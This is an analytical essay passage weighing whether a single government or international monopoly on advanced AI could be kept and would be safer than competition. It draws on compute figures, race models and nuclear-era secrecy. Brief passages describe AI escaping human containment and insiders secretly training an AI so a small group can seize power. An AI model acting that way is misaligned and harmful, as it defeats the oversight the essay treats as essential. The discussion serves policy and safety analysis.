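The table compares these figures with the two limits. The chip counts and power figures are rough calculations that assume training takes 90 days. They also assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, which is about right for a leading chip of 2023.

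| Training run | Operations | ECI score | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in MAGIC | 10<sup>24</sup> | – | 320 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | 1,900 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 | 6,800 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 | 161,000 | 225 |
| Limit in MacAskill's draft | 10<sup>27</sup> | – | 322,000 | 450 |

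Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with just over a quarter of the operations OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher. Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the number of operations would be a poor guide to what these two models can do.

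MacAskill's limit would have allowed all three models. He intends it for a later period, when leading models will be larger, but it would still have to change as algorithms improve. MAGIC's limit would have prohibited all three, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to detect a few hundred chips running for three months among the millions that businesses use.

Either limit would also weaken with time. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall every two years in the compute needed for a given performance. If that continues, a result that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>24</sup> in six years. Rendall and colleagues think algorithms are likely to improve until people can build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

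Supporters of a monopoly can reply that the monopoly developer would stay ahead because it would have better algorithms as well as far more chips. This is a good reply if the purpose is to keep a lead, but not if it is to stop everyone else from ever reaching a fixed, dangerous level, such as the ability to design a new disease. A compute limit would delay outsiders from reaching that level, and the monopoly developer would have to use the extra years to prepare.

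### A lead of months

The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the first American one. AI leads are much shorter. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

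Individual models lose first place even faster. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but the lead then changed hands 17 times in less than two and a half years, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). In Epoch AI's data, every leading model since 2023 has been American, so a project that merged the American companies would have kept the lead throughout, and only the gap with China would have mattered.

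That gap is hard to measure. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. An estimate of four months would then become closer to eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, adds that the usual comparisons run every model in the same simple setup, without the programming tools it was trained to use, and that nobody knows whether this favours open or closed models.

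Cyber skills matter more to a monopoly than average scores do, because they are among the abilities governments most want to contain. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports both his estimate and Moonshot's release, ten weeks later, of a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. The release doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be worse at breaking into computers.

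A more basic problem with comparing 4 months and 49 is that "gap" has two meanings, which the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 separates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and nearly all the published figures measure this. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. A monopoly developer needs to know the forward-looking gap, a forecast that depends on the follower's chips, staff and methods. A follower that is four months behind today could take a year to reach where the leader is now if its supply of chips ran out.

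The published gaps also come from a fairly open market. Chinese developers can read American research, hire people who have worked abroad, buy some American chips and query American models. Groves allowed the Soviet Union nothing like this, and a strict AI monopoly would stop much of it. A monopoly developer's lead would therefore probably be longer than four months, but it would have to be far longer to match the atomic lead.

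Even a short lead can be useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers have anything as good. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model came out.

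Repairs can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A few months of preparation help only if people install the repairs in time.

A lead of months might also grow. If AI systems can do much of the research needed to build better ones, each generation could arrive faster than the one before, and the leader could pull away before anyone else reacted. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also mention analysts who think spies would quickly erase any such advantage.

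### What a thief would get

A trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte if each parameter, or weight, is stored in one byte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection that carries a billion bits a second (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second = 8,000 seconds). The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would take about six hours to copy over the same connection.

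The thief would still need chips to run the model. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, 13 can hold a terabyte, so two standard servers with eight chips each could hold one copy and leave room for the model to work. The thief would also need software that fits the model's design, and engineers to write it if it wasn't stolen too. The Soviet Union faced a much larger task after Klaus Fuchs gave it the plans of the plutonium bomb, because it still had to build reactors and make the plutonium.

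But a thief with 16 chips couldn't do everything the owner can. It takes many thousands of chips to serve millions of customers or to run enough copies to speed up scientific research. The stolen model would also become outdated unless the thief could train a better one. A government that controlled the supply of chips could therefore limit what a rival gained from theft, especially if the danger came from using AI on a huge scale. This control would do much less against a small group that wanted one copy to help it plan an attack.

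The size of a model's file gives the owner some protection. If the owner limited the traffic leaving a secure data centre to a million bits a second, copying a terabyte would take 93 days, so somebody might notice before it finished. This wouldn't stop an employee with a drive, or a hacker who could change the limit.

Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that this is a cheap way to close the last part of the gap with the leading models, though Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers and strong models. Sequoia expects American companies to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop developers with government help.

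A monopoly developer that sold access to its best model would risk distillation, in which customers secretly use the model's answers to train a competitor. Keeping the model to itself would avoid this, but the developer would lose the revenue and couldn't share the benefits that were supposed to persuade other countries to join. Intelsat didn't have this problem, because using its satellites for telephone calls didn't teach customers how to build one.

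A new monopoly also could not recall the models that companies have already released, so it would cover only future ones. AISI calls the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk", and users can easily remove the safeguards. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

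### What inspectors could see

The largest training runs are hard to hide. By the rough figures in the table, training Grok 4 would have taken 161,000 chips and 225 megawatts, enough electricity for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph data centers this large, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Chip companies and electricity suppliers know who their large customers are. American officials in 1946 had no comparable way of watching Soviet reactors.

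Chesterman writes that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and that AI weapons are likely to be neither. He is right about copies of a finished model, which are cheap to make and easy to hide. But for now, training the largest models is very expensive and requires data centers that are hard to hide.

Outsiders can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing. The same data centre may be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and the two uses look similar from outside. They can look similar even from inside, because much of the computation can be the same. In the later stages of training, a model often makes many attempts at a task while a program rewards the better ones, and most of that computation is the same as in ordinary use.

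Smaller runs are even harder to notice. By the same calculation, Moonshot would have needed about 1,900 chips and 2.6 megawatts for Kimi K2.5, which would fit in one corner of a large commercial data centre. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, or divide the work among several sites and accept some delay. An improvement in algorithms may help a developer as much as a new data centre, and it leaves no physical evidence.

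Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but computation leaves no comparable material, so AI inspectors would need the operator's records or chips designed to record their own use. Rendall and colleagues say that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. They think much depends on whether governments could verify limits on AI and would tolerate the monitoring.

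A rival's success might go unnoticed too. The Soviet test of 1949 put radioactive dust into the air, American aircraft collected it, and Truman announced the test within weeks. A developer can finish a powerful AI model without a test that rivals could detect in this way, then use the model in secret for months. Meanwhile, the supposed monopoly developer could go on making plans as if it had no competitor.

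The best reply is that inspectors don't need to find every training run. As long as the most capable models require the largest data centres, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites and on the sale of new chips. They would miss smaller models, but a monopoly developer might tolerate those if it were far enough ahead. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 is a reason to doubt that the most capable models will continue to require such large training runs.

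### Companies that already exist

The atomic monopoly began inside the government. An article in Mint calls this the crucial difference, because the American government started the Manhattan Project, supervised it and understood the science. In 1946 Congress only had to move plants and weapons from the army to a civilian commission, and no company had a profitable atomic bomb business to lose.

Private companies have led the development of AI. Chesterman reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index counted for 2022. In 2021 the American government set aside $1.5 billion for non-military academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. A government that took over AI would have to recruit these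 researchers from industry or persuade them to stay on.

Companies have also invested much more in AI. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and customers' demand for computing seems to be growing faster than the supply. Shareholders would want compensation for any investment that a monopoly made useless. Belfield estimates that buying out the American companies alone would cost trillions of dollars.

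Their customers would object as well. Axios quotes executives who say businesses are switching to open-weight models because the leading closed ones are too expensive, and that a cheaper model can do routine work for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. A monopoly that banned new open-weight models would take away a product that many ordinary firms rely on. Governments found encryption difficult to restrict for the same reason, whereas hardly any business needs the smallpox virus.

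The developers aren't all in one country, either. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020. Most of them could never have afforded to train a frontier model, so a monopoly would face fewer rivals than that. The main obstacle is Chinese companies, which already sell advanced models. They are in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, when it was still looking for uranium.

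Rendall and colleagues point out that an international monopoly that included China would meet some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. In one respect, though, they are more hopeful about China than historians are about Stalin, because they see little public sign that its government is racing to build superintelligence. Nor does either China or the United States have the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. If Rendall and colleagues are right, there may be time to negotiate before either government commits itself, unless a unilateral American project provokes China first.

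Private ownership makes it easier for a government to find the developers it would need to control. Only a few American companies have enough chips to train the most capable models, and all of them operate under American law, so the government could begin by regulating them or merging their largest projects. International bodies would find this harder. Chesterman notes that organisations such as the United Nations are poorly suited to letting companies take part directly, and often oppose it.

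### How AGI differs from satellites

A government might find it easier to create a monopoly with its allies than alone or with a rival. MacAskill and Hadshar list four differences between communications satellites and AGI, each of which changes what a government would gain or lose by joining.

**The benefits of AI could be much larger than those of satellite communications.** Forethought puts the market for satellite communications at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion, and the market for AGI could be far larger. Allies might accept a small share on American terms because even that would be worth so much. MacAskill and Hadshar also think a consortium would have to share the benefits with outsiders, especially those with nuclear weapons, so that its members didn't become overwhelmingly dominant. But such large benefits could also make sharing less likely, since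 they give a government more reason to try to win all of them.

**Military uses matter more.** AGI could help with intelligence, cyber attacks, drones and weapons research, so the United States would be less willing to share it. American arms export rules could also limit sharing. They made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite systems, even though its members were mostly allies. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few countries that trust each other, such as the five English-speaking intelligence partners. That would make the consortium easier to run, but it would leave more countries with a reason to compete.

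**Governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites.** The American government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American rocket, while private companies own almost all the chips that AI developers use. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved because of AGI's cost, military value and dangers, but don't know whether this will happen soon enough.

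**The United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites.** Satellites required foreign ground stations and an international agreement on radio frequencies, but no foreign technology, while AGI requires TSMC, ASML and researchers from many countries. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position, so they could get better terms, though the talks might take longer. Their advantage could be temporary, because the United States would need them less if it built its own chip industry or once it had bought enough chips to develop AGI. Allies who want a real share of control therefore have a reason to negotiate early.

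### Would more partners mean more leaks?

A consortium would give more governments, companies and employees access to the technology, and any of them might leak it. Fuchs and Khan, for example, both got their access through a partner country. Intelsat's generous rules on sharing inventions would be reckless for a technology that the members hoped to keep from everyone else.

Supporters of a consortium can answer that it doesn't have to share everything. It could have few members, require strict security from every company it hired, and split the encrypted weights among the founders, as MacAskill proposes. A thief who broke into one ministry would then not get a usable model. But encryption can't protect what researchers know, and a new training method may be short enough to explain in a single conversation.

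Supporters of a consortium can also argue that a partnership removes some of the reasons to leak the technology. A government that owns part of the project has less need to fund a rival or encourage its companies to release open-weight models. But this argument applies only to countries the consortium admits. China had the strongest open-weight developers in 2026, and most proposed consortia would begin without it.

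## Would one developer be safer than several?

A monopoly on advanced AI might not be safer than competition, even if governments could establish and keep one. It would end the race between developers but also leave nobody able to expose the developer's mistakes or resist its power.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns the argument about racing into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

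Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other two variables are the number of teams, n, and the range of capability, μ. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so the most capable team usually wins when μ is large, but a team can win just by taking more risk when μ is small.

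Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same caution, s. If one of them considers cutting its caution by a tiny amount, ε, it has to weigh two effects:

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
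- **The loss.** The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams that each choose a level of caution from 0 to 1 without knowing their own or their rivals' capability. When capability and risk-taking matter equally to winning (μ = 1) and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (enmity, e = 1), two teams each choose a caution of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still run a 60 percent risk.

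Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, development is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so it is reckless when the second-strongest team is close behind.

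More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner out of five is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number.

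A single team in this model would always choose complete safety, because beating a rival is assumed to be the only reason to skip a precaution. A real monopoly developer might skip one to save money, meet a deadline or please a president. The teams are also assumed to know exactly how much risk they are taking, but a real developer could be badly wrong about that, with or without competitors.

### A speed limit instead of a merger

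A common speed limit could stop a race without merging the teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares competing AI companies with companies that all obey such a limit. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe would ruin every company.

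The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of new AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Companies | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three, under the common limit that is best for them jointly | 69 | 6% |

These numbers come from an invented scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's worked example, then set the strength of the commercial contest so that three companies would race at the assumed speed. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single figure.

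In Gan's model, a single company has neither reason to race, so it chooses the same slow pace as several companies under the common limit. If a government could enforce that limit, it could therefore get the full safety benefit of a merger while keeping the companies separate. A voluntary promise wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a rule for all of them.

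Rules that cover safety work but not speed would help less. In Gan's model, requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies respond to the added safety partly by racing faster. Gan likewise expects the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

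Supporters of a monopoly can reply that enforcing a limit on the speed of development requires inspectors inside every company, whereas a merged project leaves no domestic rivals to inspect. This is a reasonable point about enforcement, but it doesn't show that a single developer is safer than several well-regulated ones.

### Should rivals see each other's progress?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back together. If it is high, racing all the time is not a stable outcome, and the leader pauses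 until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

Mutual restraint becomes harder when companies can hide what they have built until they release it, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want companies to be open about their internal capabilities.

The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their caution only once. Learning that a rival is close can tempt such a team to take risks, but it can't help the team respond to a rival that speeds up later. AI companies revise their plans every few months, so the newer model seems more realistic on this point. But it doesn't prove that companies would hold back enough, because the companies in it care only about their own lost profits, and a disaster could harm the public far more than it harmed them.

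*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from a game in which two people competed in a simplified AI race. Falling behind led players to develop less safely. A national monopoly would remove this pressure on domestic companies, but a country that was behind would still face it.

### How careful were state monopolies?

None of these models allows for a monopoly developer that is careless for its own reasons. History has several examples.

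The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants that made material for American nuclear weapons. From 1954 it also had conflicting legal duties to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s its scientists estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill up to 45,000 people. The Commission didn't publish the estimate until 1973. Congress abolished the Commission the following year and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

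Four releases of dangerous material from American and Soviet weapons programmes stayed secret for very different lengths of time:

| Event | Known harm or exposure | How long the government hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, United States, mostly 1944–47 | About 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine over the plant's life; no proven death toll | About 40 years |
| Castle Bravo, Marshall Islands, March 1954 | About 240 islanders, 28 Americans and 23 Japanese fishermen exposed; one fisherman died | About 10 days; the full extent, almost a year |
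| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, September 1957 | About 270,000 people in the contaminated area, over 10,000 of them moved; no reliable death toll | About 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, April 1979 | At least 66 deaths from anthrax | 13 years |

Hanford's plants released radioactive iodine when workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The iodine settled on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Most of the releases came from hurried wartime and early post-war production. But in December 1949 operators deliberately released iodine by processing fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, partly to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The "Green Run", as it was called, released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine, several hundred times as much as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

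The neighbours learned about the releases only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of records. A federal study later examined 3,440 people who had been children nearby and found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. The doses were uncertain because the releases had been kept secret for 40 years.

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly contribute. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the worst affected. Many of the children from Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, later developed thyroid tumours. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that some people had been exposed but falsely said they had no burns. A few days later a Japanese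 fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port with its crew suffering from radiation sickness. One of them died that September, though doctors have disputed how far radiation was to blame.

At Kyshtym, a tank of liquid waste from the Soviet plutonium programme exploded after its cooling system failed. Soviet officials moved villagers away over the next two years without explaining why. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

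The anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk came from a military laboratory that was producing it in breach of the treaty against biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and scientists later showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Secrecy lasted longest where outsiders couldn't see the harm. The *Lucky Dragon* carried evidence of Castle Bravo to Japan, which had a free press, whereas Hanford's iodine was invisible and fell on people who had no reason to suspect it. Foreign governments didn't reliably expose accidents. The Central Intelligence Agency had reports of the Kyshtym disaster by about 1960 and kept them secret, although the American government publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980.

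### What the accidents can't prove

These accidents are evidence against trusting a developer simply because it has no domestic competitors, but they are weaker evidence that monopoly causes accidents. The American and Soviet programmes were racing each other, which was one reason Hanford and Kyshtym produced plutonium so hastily. Both governments would have kept weapons work secret even if several companies had been doing it. A monopoly with no foreign rival might have been more careful.

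Competing companies hide dangers too. American tobacco companies competed for customers for decades while jointly denying that smoking caused cancer. Competing AI companies also had serious safety incidents in 2026, though the public learned of several within months.

### Airlines

A dangerous technology can become much safer with many operators, as commercial aviation did. Worldwide, roughly one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022 the risk had fallen by a factor of 39, to about one death per 13.7 million boardings.

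Airlines compete for passengers but share rules and information about accidents. Under international standards, investigators look for the causes of a crash to prevent another one, not to assign blame. They normally publish a final report, so all airlines can learn from one airline's crash. Since 1976, American pilots and other staff have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which runs no airline and can't punish them.

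Competition has also made flying more dangerous at times. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after its rival Airbus offered airlines a more efficient aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American regulators had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. Having several regulators helped, because China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

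But aviation differs from nuclear weapons work in too many other ways for the comparison to show that competition made flying safer. Airlines can't easily hide a crash, and frightened passengers can refuse to fly. Engineers have millions of flights to learn from, and no crash threatens the whole world. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts would have saved lives under a monopoly too.

The effect of monopoly can't be isolated in the case of the Soviet airline Aeroflot either, even though it was a monopoly in the same industry. Aeroflot had a poor safety record, and the government often kept its domestic crashes out of the news, but that government hid bad news in most industries.

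Aviation shows that several organisations can share safety information without merging. AI companies could copy this by reporting near misses to an independent body. But they would have less experience to draw on than airlines, and the most serious AI accident might leave nobody able to study it.

### Merging the American projects

In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought analysed what would happen if the United States had one AGI project instead of several. They think a merger would reduce racing among American companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow the companies without merging them, and teams inside one project can also compete with each other. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

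A merger could also end some useful competition. Rival companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might lengthen its lead by pooling its chips, which would give it time to pause when AI became dangerous. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might merge its own projects or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Pausing might also be politically difficult, however large the lead, if politicians had created the project to beat China.

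A single project would probably get more government help with security, but it could also have more to protect. Thieves can attack through people and buildings, and a very large project might have more of both than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to keep model weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which has great resources and would try harder.

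Some critics of a single project worry most that it would concentrate power. It could keep its best AI for itself, because no competitor would force it to sell access. It would probably also become closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Someone inside the project might secretly train the AI to favour a small group, and there would be fewer independent experts to notice. In the worst case, that group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country.

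Rules could reduce these dangers, for example by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a powerful project could get such rules changed, while a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive. This is why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger. They are much more confident that nobody should feel sure either way, and they think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

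### Replies

Defenders of a single project can answer that regulation might fail. Forethought accepts this, since it is hard to write good rules for dangers that nobody has much experience with. A merger looks considerably better if the realistic alternative is an unregulated race.

Another reply is that each additional project adds another chance of disaster. If every project had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one losing control would be 5 percent with one project, 14 percent with three (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>) and 23 percent with five. Similarly, if thieves had an independent 20 percent chance of stealing the weights from each of three projects, they would have a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A single project would therefore be safer from theft overall if its own risk was below 49 percent, even if it was easier to steal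 from than any one of the three.

These calculations assume that projects fail independently and can't help each other. But a company that found a reliable way to control AI could share it, and its AI might help defend against someone else's. With a single project, everyone depends on that project finding the method. Whether this help outweighs the added risk of having more projects depends mostly on whether defending against a dangerous AI is about as easy as attacking with one. If attackers have a large advantage, one failure could outweigh several successes, and fewer projects would be safer.

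People also disagree about whether AI with the wrong goals or concentrated power is the greater danger. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could share all their worries about concentrated power and still want a single project.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who say the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. American law also discourages monopolies, and the government can work closely with several contractors, as it does in defence.

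### Could a coalition prevent dictatorship?

William MacAskill argues in a January 2026 Forethought note that shared control would reduce the danger of dictatorship. He reasons that if AI systems rapidly improve themselves, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it is in effect a world government. If one country controlled the project and its government turned authoritarian, nobody inside could stop it, whereas other governments could resist if they shared control.

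MacAskill also prefers a government project to a private one. Company law isn't designed to restrain political power, and a chief executive whose AI obeyed him might ignore the board. But MacAskill thinks a company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because the government of its home country starts with far more power and could take the company over.

MacAskill would limit the coalition to democratic countries. He cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join his project. He argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people widens representation far more than going from that coalition to the whole world. These are reasons to prefer a coalition if the project might become a world government,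 but he doesn't claim that they settle the question overall.

The argument works only if the partners can stop the project. In MacAskill's own plan the United States would hold just over half the votes, so the partners would have to rely on the decisions that need wider consent and on their physical control of data centres. They would also need to know what was happening. Urenco's partners had a formal veto over transfers of centrifuge technology, but the Dutch government didn't tell the others about Khan for years.

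A coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. Other countries might restrain a purely American project by threatening to cut off chips or chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members, fewer outsiders could make that threat. The coalition would be safer against a takeover by one member, but outsiders would have less leverage if its members agreed to dominate everyone else.

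### If nobody can control it

Some critics object to any authorised developer. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a very powerful AI, it will be just as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a private company. Guards and inspectors who can stop thieves may not be able to contain an AI much cleverer than they are.

The objection is right about any particular AI system, because a single developer can't correct an error that none of its own experts notice. Castle Bravo's designers worked for an official programme with excellent scientists, and the explosion was still two and a half times as large as they predicted.

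But a monopoly could still affect whether anyone builds the system at all. Competing companies may go ahead because each expects another to do so. A single developer could stop. MAGIC, the plan for one international facility, would require the developer to wait until it could prove its models safe. This helps only if the developer is willing to wait for years while politicians and investors ask for results. That objection applies more strongly to MacAskill's consortium, which would initially speed AI up.

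If control turned out to be impossible, the consistent policy would be to ban everyone from building such AI, including an official laboratory. Governments might also find it easier to persuade other countries to accept such a ban.
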